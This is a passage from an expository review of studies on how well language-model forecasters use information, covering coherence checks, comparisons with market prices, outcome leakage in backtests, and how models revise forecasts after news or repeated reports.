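The team mainly wanted to judge forecasters on questions that will not resolve for years. This works only if more coherent forecasters are also more accurate, so the team compared coherence with accuracy on questions that had already resolved, using forecasters built on eight models of the time. Scores on the conditional check above had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets.

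Better models may be better at everything, so as a rough control, Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on a general knowledge exam. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions, so the conditional check predicted accuracy better than the exam did. But there were few forecasters, and the team left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

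Even o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, often gave incoherent probabilities. The team counted a violation when a pair of answers was at least as inconsistent as 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, which their measure scores the same as 40% and 50%. o1-mini's answers were violations on 58% of the negation pairs from forecasting websites and 52% of those from news articles.

Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions and then adjusted its answers to fit together. The answers became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because correcting incoherence is guaranteed to lower the squared error only for the related questions taken together. Accuracy on the original question can rise or fall, and the guaranteed gain is small. For the 40% and 50% pair, it is 0.0025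 per question, which a few surprising outcomes would easily hide.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, using 100 events from Prophet Arena, their benchmark of prediction market questions. They asked five models for the probability of "yes" and separately for that of "no", then averaged the first with 100% minus the second. The Brier score improved by between 0.002 and 0.008 for four models and worsened by 0.007 for Llama 4 Scout. Differences this small could be due to chance. The average's Brier score can never be worse than the mean of the two answers' scores, but it can be worse than the better answer's score.

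Models on the full benchmark looked almost perfectly coherent. When exactly one of an event's possible outcomes could happen, the probabilities they gave those outcomes summed to about 100% in more than 99% of cases. But each prompt asked about all the outcomes together, the same condition in which GPT-OSS-120B was coherent.

### What it means when a market price predicts the error

Economists compare two forecasts of the same thing with an encompassing regression. Applied to a model and a market price, it is

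outcome − model = λ · (market − model) + noise.

The left side is the model's forecast error. Adding the model's forecast to both sides gives

outcome = (1 − λ) · model + λ · market + noise,

so λ is the weight on the market price in the best mixture of the two. Suppose a model gives a 55% chance of an interest rate cut and the market gives 70%. If λ is 0, the best forecast is the model's 55%, and the model is said in the jargon to encompass the market. If λ is 1, the best forecast is the market's 70%. If λ is 0.8, it is 67%.

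If an efficient model had the price, λ should be zero, because nothing in the model's information set predicts its errors. If the model did not have the price, almost any λ is compatible with efficiency.

| λ | Best forecast | If the model had the price | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model's | The price predicts none of its error | The price adds nothing to its forecast |
| Between 0 and 1 | A mixture | It used the price inefficiently | Each source may have lacked some of the other's information |
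| 1 | The market's | It would have done better to repeat the price | Traders may have known everything it knew, and more |

Suppose only traders know about the announcements in the earlier example. Market prices are then 50% and 10%, while the model's probability is always 30%. The model's errors average +0.2 when the market is 20 points higher and −0.2 when it is 20 points lower, so λ is 1 even though the model is efficient.

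### Withholding the outside forecast, then showing it

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) ran the comparison in both directions on 4,974 resolved questions. The outside forecasts came from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and, for economic and other data series, standard statistical methods. Four open models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, forecast the same questions without web search.

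In the main experiment, the models did not see the outside forecast. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, against 0.0757 for the outside forecast after recalibration on earlier questions. A mixture of all the sources scored 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the outside forecast alone, so the models' forecasts contained some information that the market and crowd forecasts did not fully reflect. The models' weight in the mixture averaged 0.20 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the gain from including the models was too small to distinguish from zero. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the overall gain was similar in size but statistically inconclusive.

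The models didn't have the price, so its large weight doesn't show whether they were efficient. In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing efficiency, Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the outside forecast and asked again.

| | Outside forecast withheld | Outside forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Average distance from the outside forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
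| Combination value | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |
| Models' combined weight in the best mixture | 0.133 | 0.063 |

The combination value is the reduction in squared error from adding the models' forecasts to the outside forecast. When the models saw the outside forecast, their own scores improved slightly, but the combination value fell by about half. Their forecasts had moved towards the outside forecast and lost some of the differences that made them useful in combination with it.

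An efficient model with both sources of information could form the best mixture itself, so its forecast would already contain the whole improvement of 0.00153 and its weight would be close to 1. The actual weight of 0.063 corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.94, compared with zero for an efficient model, though the match is only rough because the weight combines four models. These models were given the outside forecast and still departed from it in ways that mostly made their answers worse.

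This verdict relies partly on hindsight, because Tiwari and colleagues estimated the best weights from resolved questions, while the models had no record of how reliable they or the outside source had been. The models were also fairly old and had no access to news. In the EvolveCast study, discussed in a later section, showing models the human forecast did not help them either.

### Five points in the life of a market

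A market's price usually becomes more informative as the market nears its close. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points, from just after opening to just before closing. Each model made each forecast once with web search and once without, for 15,000 forecasts. The searches returned only pages from before the forecast date.

With search, four of the ten models beat the market price at the opening. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a mean squared error 17% below the market's. Near the close, all ten models had errors between 1.7 and 2.7 times the market's. Late prices are often close to 0% or 100% and nearly always right, so the market's error is small and even a modest gap produces a large ratio. The higher ratios therefore do not mean that the models' own forecasts got worse.

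The same effect helps explain why models looked best on the most uncertain markets. When the price was between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten models had lower error than the price, and Claude's error was 30% lower. A price near 50% has a squared error of about 0.25 whichever way the market resolves, so a forecaster has a lot of room to improve on it. Claude disagreed with such prices by more than 20 points in 68 cases and was more accurate in 81% of them. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, Claude was more accurate in only 20% of such disagreements. Many of these cases are repeated forecasts for the same market, and Lee and colleagues gave no confidence intervals.

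Lee and colleagues withheld the prices so that the models would not anchor on them. A less informed forecaster would therefore be expected to show the late gap. Traders could follow events continuously, and some may have had private knowledge, whereas a model had only what it had learned in training and what it found in a few searches. Search also helped every model most near the close, which suggests that missing information explains much of the gap. Lee and colleagues did not fit a mixture of model and market, so their results do not give a value for λ.

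Comparing forecasts made with and without search tests efficiency independently of the market price, because a forecaster that uses information well cannot expect to do worse by getting more of it. Search improved every model's overall score, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On political markets, it hurt seven of the ten models. Without search, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics, but with search its squared error was 48% higher than the market's. This looks like a misuse of information, although there were only 30 political markets and all the models forecast the same ones, so a few unusual outcomes could have produced much of the effect.

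### Models that had the price

On Prophet Arena, every model's prompt for an event contained the same news, collected by a search agent, and the latest Kalshi prices. Yang and colleagues evaluated 23 model versions on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 |
| Market price | 0.187 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 |
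| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 |

Of the 23 versions, 21 scored worse than the price they were given, as did most forecasters in Dominus's count on ForecastBench. The differences are within sampling error for the leading models. The weaker models clearly did worse than the price, and this can't be because they didn't know it.

Noise in the recorded answers might explain some of the failures. A model that reported the market price plus a random error would also have a λ of 1 and a worse Brier score than the market. The error needed to produce the gap in Brier scores is the square root of that gap. For Grok 4 it is about 4 percentage points, which is plausible. For Llama 4 Scout it is about 18 points, but rewording the prompt changed that model's score by less than 0.005 on the 100-event subset, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

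Some models may have added information to the market price, while others seem unable to use it well. Sports made up 76% of the events in the full set. On a smaller set of 152 events balanced across subjects, GPT-5 scored 0.128, the market 0.149 and Llama 4 Scout 0.210.

Timing mattered on Prophet Arena, as it did in TimeSeek. Several leading models beat the market well before an event resolved, but the market pulled ahead as resolution approached. Yang and colleagues suggest that market prices reflect breaking news faster than model forecasts do, so they left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results. That explanation works for TimeSeek, where the models had no prices, but it is much less convincing for Prophet Arena, where the price in the prompt already reflected any news that had moved the market. A model could benefit from that news without reading it by giving the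 price enough weight. The late gap on Prophet Arena is therefore better evidence of inefficiency than the larger one in TimeSeek.

A model's forecasts may be too cautious, meaning too close to 50%. Yang and colleagues plotted model forecasts against prices, using only markets that resolved "yes", and found that most models gave lower probabilities than the market, especially when the price was close to 100%. The models could have been hedging towards 50%, or they could have been leaning towards "no" on every question. Telling these apart would require data from markets that resolved "no".

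Models may also count the same news twice. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, the market price for Real Madrid was about 74%. GPT-4o lowered this to 70%, citing the team's line-up problems and its adjustment to a new coach. Given the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it to 79%, partly because Al Hilal's top scorer was injured. All of these facts came from published articles that traders could also read, so the price probably reflected them already. A forecaster that starts from the price should move away from it only for information that traders lacked or misjudged.

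## Past events whose outcomes the model may already know

Testing forecasts requires known outcomes, and waiting for them can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, in which they ask a model about events that have already happened and tell it to answer as of an earlier date. This can produce thousands of scored forecasts in a day. But the model's training text may describe what happened. In that case, the tester no longer knows the model's information set, and every test of efficiency depends on knowing it.

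The difficulty remains even if the model is told to ignore later knowledge, as in the EvolveCast study in the next section. If the model follows this instruction, its forecasts leave out information it has, so that information may predict its errors. Otherwise, its use of later knowledge is mistaken for forecasting skill.

### How half-remembered outcomes distort the tests

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture:

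recorded forecast = (1 − w) · honest forecast + w · outcome.

The honest forecast is the one the model would give using only information from before the forecast date. The weight w is 0 if the model has memorized nothing about the outcome and 1 if its forecast repeats the outcome.

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 50 events, 35 events happen in the first group and 15 in the second. A calibrated model gives each event in the first group a 70% probability and each event in the second 30%. An overconfident model gives 90% and 10%. Both models then partly remember the outcomes, with w = 0.32.

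| | Sensible model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 70% and 30% | 90% and 10% |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz slope | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Recorded forecasts, events that happened | 80% and 52% | 93% and 39% |
| Recorded forecasts, events that did not | 48% and 20% | 61% and 7% |
| Slope with leakage | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Brier score with leakage | 0.097 | 0.116 |

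Leakage makes the sensible model appear underconfident. A tester who saw the slope of 1.74 would recommend moving its forecasts away from 50%, which would make its forecasts of future events worse. The overconfident model now passes with a slope of one and an intercept of zero, although its forecasts without leakage were no better than always answering 50%. A calibration chart would reveal the problem in this artificial case, since none of the events given 61% happened, but the pattern would be harder to see in real data, where w varies between questions. At w = 1, all the errors are zero and the model passes every test.

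Even a faint memory of the outcome can noticeably reduce a model's measured error. Mixing the outcome into the forecast with weight w multiplies each squared error by (1 − w)², so a model that moves halfway to the outcome removes 75% of its squared error, and one that moves 30% of the way removes 51%.

### Asking what the model remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, use a three-step method that measures a model's memory separately from its forecast. They use Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta whose training data end in December 2023, to predict stock returns from news headlines.

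The first step is to ask the model whether a company's share price went up or down on a given date. This recall query includes only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, and the model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The Lookahead Propensity is the sum of the token probabilities of "up" and "down". In July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. When asked about that day without being shown any news, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

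The next test checks whether these memories contain real information. The model's probability of "up" minus its probability of "down" predicted returns, but only in the half of the sample with the higher Lookahead Propensity.

Finally they ask for the forecast itself. The model reads a headline and calls it good, neutral or bad for the share price, scored as +1, 0 or −1. The accuracy regression is

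next-day return = a · forecast + b · LAP + c · (forecast × LAP) + firm and date effects + remainder,

where LAP is the Lookahead Propensity. A positive c means that forecasts predict returns better where the model remembers more, which is the sign of contamination. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in the forecast went with an extra return of 0.14 percentage points where LAP was zero and 0.30 where it was one.

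Gao and colleagues repeated the exercise with transcripts of companies' earnings calls, which the model used to predict investment spending two quarters later. The effects below are in percentage points of return for headlines and percentage points of investment relative to assets for calls. A t-statistic above about 2 is conventionally significant.

| | Observations | Effect of forecast alone | t-statistic of c |
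|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, before the cutoff | 91,357 | 0.21 | 3.64 |
| Headlines, after | 7,568 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Earnings calls, before | 106,994 | 0.55 | 2.01 |
| Earnings calls, after | 6,744 | 0.23 | 1.35 |

The best evidence that LAP measures memory is that it falls to almost zero at the cutoff. In the headline data, 23% of the earlier values were at least 0.95, while every value for 2024 was below 0.0001. The loss of significance in c adds little evidence, because once LAP barely varies, the regression could hardly detect an interaction even if one existed.

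Something other than memory could also explain the positive c before the cutoff. Days with heavy press coverage tend to have large price moves, so a good headline might go with a larger return on those days even for a model with no memory of them. The regression has no term for the usual size of the moves. The headline forecasts also predicted returns more strongly after the cutoff than before it, so memory cannot have been their only source of accuracy. The test can indicate that contamination is present, but it doesn't estimate how much of the accuracy comes from it.

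### Changing the date

A second approach needs no outcomes. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave models the current American interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and asked them to forecast one of the three a year ahead. One prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005 and included an instruction not to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 apart from the figures supplied. The other prompt had the same figures and instruction but gave the date as 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would use the same information both times, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

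They did this with Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, drawing 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for its fake counterpart. No model passed for any of the three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. A clear difference at one date is enough to reject the null hypothesis, but the forecasts differed visibly at many dates, especially around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

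The models' explanations suggest why. Given the figures for November 2008 with the real date, the models usually described the start of a recession, but with the fake date they emphasised inflation more. For May 2021, they forecast faster growth with the real date and attributed it to recovery from the pandemic.

These failures show that the models used forbidden information, but not necessarily that they had learned the outcomes. The prohibition covered the three years before the forecast date, so a model could violate it by using facts that a forecaster would have known at the time, such as that a financial crisis was under way in November 2008. In the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read closely, direct references to anything after the forecast date were rare.

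Their second test moves the knowledge limit up to the real forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest, and the models failed again. They may have failed because they knew the outcomes, or because of what the authors call context bias. A model knows far more about the circumstances of 2020 than it will know about those of 2030, so its accuracy on past events may overstate its future accuracy even if no outcome leaks. At least one answer openly used events after the forecast date. Qwen3, forecasting inflation as of August 2008, relied on the sharp fall in oil prices in "late 2008 and early 2009".

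Both tests assume that the date itself doesn't affect the forecasts of a model without knowledge of the period. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the limit near the models' release and varying the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts shifted somewhat, and some of Qwen3's depended on the time of year, but in most cases the shifts were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. Even if a model had passed, it might have used later knowledge in both prompts and arrived at the same forecasts.

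### Estimating how much leakage improved the score

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split the questions by date. Four of the five did significantly better relative to the crowd's forecasts on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. None could have memorised the outcomes, but their knowledge was more up to date for the earlier questions.

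Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester cannot distinguish fresh knowledge from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions there are. They suggest two further sources of information. The first is the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move away from the cutoff, but the model can remember outcomes only from before it, so a sudden rise in error at the cutoff indicates leakage. The second is a similar model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Subtracting its change in error across the cutoff from the tested model's change gives the leakage, provided that the two models' legitimate knowledge fades in the same way. The adjusted Brier score is the measured score plus the estimated leakage, so a measured score of 0.10 with leakage of 0.03 becomes 0.13.

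To validate the method, they trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same text, except that invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. With 64 reports per question, the copy that saw the outcomes had a Brier score better by 0.063, with the advantage ranging from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest. With one report per question, the advantage was about 0.01.

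The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052, about twice the true average gain of 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". This led the first copy to lower its probabilities by about 10 points even on later questions that no report had mentioned, which worsened its scores on those questions. Leaked outcomes can therefore make a model look biased on questions whose answers it has never seen.

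The comparison with control models found no significant jump for four leading models at their own cutoffs, but it could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11. Bridgewater's correction for hedging gained just 0.005, so leakage too small for this method to detect could easily be larger than the effects that efficiency tests look for. A more sensitive comparison, with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made before the events, found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and jumps at dates where there should be none reached 0.048, so the result is good evidence of leakage but a rough measure of its size. Zhang and Stadie do not use it to calculate an adjusted score.

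Zhang and Stadie also use the Mincer–Zarnowitz test to detect leaks. Their statistic is the covariance between forecast and error, which is positive exactly when the slope is above one. For an otherwise calibrated model, it is positive when memory is partial and zero when memory is absent or complete, so the apparent hesitancy of the sensible model above becomes evidence of a leak. The test works only after the tester has removed any ordinary miscalibration, using questions known to be free of leaks. It detected the planted leaks, but on real forecasts the result changed with the calibration method, and Zhang and Stadie treat it as a secondary check. They cite but do not run Patton and Timmermann's tests of rationality across horizons, which use the fact that an efficient forecaster's expected squared error cannot grow as the event approaches. A model that remembers the outcome equally well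 at every horizon would still pass such a test.

### Leaks through search and the choice of questions

A model that doesn't remember an outcome may still find it through web search. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for pages from before October 2024 and found one dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. Websites update pages without changing their dates. Search engines also use present knowledge to rank old pages. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic gave prominence to the city's virology institute. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo and likewise favours instead searching copies of the web saved before the questions resolved.

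A tester can also look for leaks in the model's stated reasons. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits these reasons into separate claims and determines when each became known. This can identify a leaked fact, but the model's explanation may leave out a leaked fact that influenced its forecast.

The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose a tester in 2024 collects resolved questions, including one that asks whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be "yes", because nobody could know it was "no" until 2036. A forecaster that doesn't know how the tester chose the questions will seem to give "yes" too low a probability, even if it misused no information, while one that works it out will seem to have foreseen the events. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published dataset and 10% of another could be answered this way. They propose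 keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test.

Questions written from news reports can also hint at their answers, because reporters mostly write about things that happened. Few people would have thought to ask in advance whether police would find a body in a bin on a particular street in Detroit, so the question itself suggests that they did. On one dataset of this kind, a small 2021 model trained on earlier questions got more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right without being given any news articles.

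Two more of the faults directly affect efficiency tests. Stated cutoffs are unreliable, so a tester may wrongly assume that a model doesn't know a question's outcome. Models may also have seen human forecasts of the same events in training or search results. If a model has seen the market price and the tester thinks it hasn't, the tester may misinterpret a large weight on the price in an encompassing regression.

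### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Asking about unresolved events prevents outcomes from leaking through either training or search, and Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard. It doesn't by itself prevent selection bias. If a tester asks whether certain events will happen by the end of 2027 and scores only the questions that have resolved after three months, nearly all of the answers will be "yes". To avoid this, the tester has to wait until every question has resolved or ask only questions with early deadlines.

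Waiting for outcomes limits what the tests can cover. Companies replace their models within months, so results on year-long questions usually describe a model that few people still use. Forecasts of nearer events can be scored sooner, but skill at forecasting next week may not carry over to forecasting next year.

Excluding events whose outcomes the model may know also reduces the sample size. With a Brier score of 0.2 and 300 independent questions, a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting an average error only if the error is about 7 percentage points or more. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point error requires about 3,900 questions. The test needs even more questions if their outcomes are related, and a test of how a model revises its forecasts needs several forecasts for each question.

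Testing a model on questions that resolved after its release is safer than relying on its stated cutoff, because the weights normally stay fixed after release. Any search results the model sees must still come from pages saved before the outcomes were known. Fewer such questions are available as companies train on more recent text and release models faster. Open models can be kept and tested years later, when many more questions have resolved, but by then their knowledge of the world is out of date.

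## Updating on news: the EvolveCast study

Asking a model for a second forecast after news arrives lets a tester examine how it revises its opinion, as well as how accurate it is. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) did this for real events in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using a test called EvolveCast. They concluded that models often revise their forecasts in the right direction but by much too little. Their scores don't establish that the revisions are too small, and other studies have found models revising too much, especially in response to repeated reports.

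### A forecast before and after a headline

The questions come from Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into a running "community prediction". Yuan and colleagues kept yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that news had arrived, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the one closest to it in meaning. This gave 1,613 question-headline pairs, with some questions appearing several times.

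EvolveCast tested six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were "reasoning" models that DeepSeek made by further training small Qwen and Llama models, and three were ordinary models from the same families. Each model forecast every question twice. The first prompt gave the question's date, and the second gave the article's date and headline. Both told the model that it had no access to later information, an instruction that models often fail to follow, as the previous section described. The model answered on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"). The study rescaled these answers to run from 0 to 1 and judged each revision against the change in the crowd's forecast.

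The models' revisions matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in 22% to 35% of cases. Picking one of the three at random would match in a third of cases. The reasoning models matched the crowd more often than their ordinary counterparts. They improved further when asked only for the direction and not for probabilities, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matching the crowd in 47% of cases and the Llama model in 49%.

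More information brought little or no gain when the models gave probabilities:

| Reasoning model | Latest headline only | All headlines so far | Latest headline and the human forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 35% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 34% | 30% | 31% |

The mean squared difference between a model's revision and the crowd's was between 0.023 and 0.027, which corresponds to a typical gap of 15 or 16 percentage points. The models' forecasts were also further from the crowd's after the revisions than before.

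### Why these scores do not show underreaction

If the crowd moves up by 20 points, a model that moves up by 4 points and one that moves up by 36 both miss by 16. Both have a squared difference of 0.0256, even though the first underreacted and the second overreacted. *Hearsay or Fact?* also notes that Yuan and colleagues did not directly compare the sizes of the models' and the crowd's movements.

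The crowd's movements are also on a different scale from the models'. Before comparing them, Yuan and colleagues converted the crowd's probability P with the formula

h = σ((ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). They describe no such conversion for the models' answers, only the rescaling from 1–10.

| Crowd's probability | After conversion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
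| 75% | 64% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 73% |

The formula converts a probability of 100% to 73%. When a crowd moves 30 points, from 60% to 90%, the converted values differ by only about 13 points. A model that exactly copied the crowd's move would have a squared difference of 0.027, slightly worse than the average for any of the six models. The formula changes the size of movements much less below 50%.

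P is also the crowd's probability for the outcome that eventually occurred, whereas the model gives the probability of "yes". When the crowd grows more confident in a correct "no", P rises, but a model that agrees with the crowd lowers its probability of "yes". If the researchers applied the formula as they describe it, this would count as a mismatch.

The 1–10 scale causes another mismatch. If the crowd moves from 62% to 64%, a model whose estimates match the crowd's will probably answer 6 both times. The test counts this as a failure because it treats any movement by the crowd as a change of direction. The smallest change the model can make is one step, or about 10 points. Rounding may also partly explain why showing models the human forecast did not help, since even a model that copied the forecast would often have given the same answer twice.

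The crowd and the model also responded to different evidence. The crowd's shift is measured from the question's date to the article's date and may reflect months of news, while the model was given one headline. If five developments raised the crowd's forecast from 20% to 50%, a model that moved by 6 points on the last of them may have moved by the right amount. Even the prompts with all the headlines included only those that the search had selected. Time also matters, because an event that must happen by December becomes less likely as December approaches without it. A third prompt with the later date but no headline would separate this effect from that of the news.

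Yuan and colleagues have some evidence of caution. When asked only for the direction, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models answered "still" too often. But the smallest model often answered "up" when the crowd's probability had fallen or stayed the same. In the probability test, when the crowd's probability hadn't changed, the larger models changed theirs more if they were given more headlines. The models are also small and old, so even a sound finding might not apply to the ones people now use for forecasting.

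### A regression that would show the sign

The test that would settle the matter relates errors to revisions:

outcome − new forecast = a + b · (new forecast − old forecast) + remainder.

A positive b indicates underreaction and a negative b indicates overreaction. Suppose a model raises its forecast from 40% to 50% after a certain kind of news, and that such events happen 60% of the time. The average error is +0.10 after a revision of +0.10, so b = 1 and the model should have moved twice as far. If the model had instead raised its forecast to 70%, the average error would be −0.10 after a revision of +0.30, so b would be −1/3 and the model should have moved two-thirds as far.

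Yuan and colleagues chose not to score models against outcomes because that would penalise reasonable uncertainty. The regression avoids this problem because an efficient forecaster's errors average zero whatever the size of the revision.

The dataset may be large enough for a useful test. If revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points and the Brier score is 0.16, then 1,613 independent pairs give b a standard error of about 0.10, which is small enough to detect a value of 0.3 reliably. The true standard error would be larger because some questions appear more than once.

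Measurement noise would bias the result towards overreaction. An updated answer that is too high by chance increases the revision and lowers the error. If the random noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 5 points and genuine revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points, an efficient forecaster will have a b of about −0.17.

### Counting the same report twice

Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance, then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. The odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, and the probability to 56%. Other websites then reprint the report. If they would have reprinted it whether or not it was true, the reprints add no evidence and the forecast should stay at 56%. A model that treats each copy as independent evidence triples the odds each time.

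| Copies read | Correct forecast | Forecast if every copy counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 56% | 79% |
| 3 | 56% | 92% |

With two copies, the forecast is 23 points too high, which adds 0.054 to the expected Brier score. In the regression above, a revision of +0.49 would go with an average error of −0.23, so b would be about −0.5. If the second outlet did some of its own checking, the correct answer lies between the two columns.

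A tester can detect this fault without waiting for outcomes, because any change in response to an exact copy is a mistake. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran such a test on questions of fact in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, one from a government agency and the other from a social media user. Most models favoured the agency. When the user's table appeared twice under the same name, all 13 favoured the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the second copy was attributed to a different user, but only 6 points when a single table named both users. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models much more than adding a second source.

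*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) studied how extra articles affect forecasts, using 500 resolved questions and three forecasting systems built on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one system, a single invented article that favoured the event raised the forecast by 13 points on average, and ten raised it by 27. This isn't clear evidence of double counting, because the articles had different wording and apparently different publishers. A reader who could not tell that they had a common origin should also have raised their forecast further with each one.

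Lu and Zhang's control test provides better evidence that the systems react to news when they shouldn't. Adding five balanced articles, which favoured neither outcome, raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points. Forecasts also tended to rise with the number of genuine articles the systems retrieved, from an average of 20% with none to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of all the events happened. Likely events may attract more coverage, which could explain part of that increase. Attributing the invented articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made almost no difference.

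### Rumours and reported facts

Forecasters should also give less weight to rumours than to established facts. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions, with and without up to ten news extracts. Without news, one model correctly answered that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, but it changed its answer after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely. Headlines about record highs raised a model's confidence that the S&P 500 would close above 6,050 from 0.34 to 0.54, but the index did not close above that level. Karkar and Chopra call these errors "rumour overweighting" and "recency bias". But they chose the examples after seeing the outcomes, and an event given a 54% chance should fail to happen nearly half the time.

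In a third example, the error came from misunderstanding rather than excessive weight. The question was about applications to MATS, an academic programme, but the search returned news of the Mid-America Trucking Show.

Over all 150 questions, news raised GPT-5's correct answers from 94 to 99 and lowered the other three models' by 3 to 6. All of these changes could be due to chance. The Brier scores are less reliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly, yet its Brier score for them was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Some of the recorded numbers were probably the model's confidence in "no", the same confusion that affected Nel's Kalshi study.

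*Hearsay or Fact?* isolates the effect of attribution by changing only how the prompt introduces a piece of information. Each item describes an everyday scene and asks how likely a statement about it is to be true. The prompt then adds a fact that makes the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, probability estimates from the 15 tested configurations moved by 16 to 29 points on average in the expected direction. The second wording reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 configurations, with no clear reduction in the other two.

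Some reduction is sensible because a stranger may be wrong, but nobody knows how large it should be, and the study does not claim that models move too much or too little. GPT-6.1 Sol's results are still odd. Hearsay reduced the effect of unfavourable facts from 24.7 to 16.5 points, but of favourable facts only from 25.9 to 23.3. More of the model's updates also went the wrong way with hearsay (12%, up from 9%), which simple discounting would not explain.

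The answer format affected some models more than others. When the prompt asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's average movement fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8. A tester could therefore make Qwen3-8B look much less responsive just by changing how the prompt asks for a probability.

### Newer models

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models by replaying the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. The models, working as agents, could search an archive that grew each day and revise their answers to 330 open-ended questions at any time. For each question, they could give up to five possible answers, each with a probability.

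| GPT-5.5's forecasts | Top answer correct |
|---|---|
| No new articles after the start | 17.9% |
| Revised as news arrived | 24.8% |
| Made from scratch the day before resolution | 31.2% |

The later news could improve accuracy by at least 13.3 points, and revising captured only 6.9 of them. This looks like underreaction, but the model could also have fallen behind the news by not returning to some questions, even if it would have weighed every article correctly. When it started from scratch, it considered one question at a time, whereas during the replay it had to choose which of many open questions to revisit.

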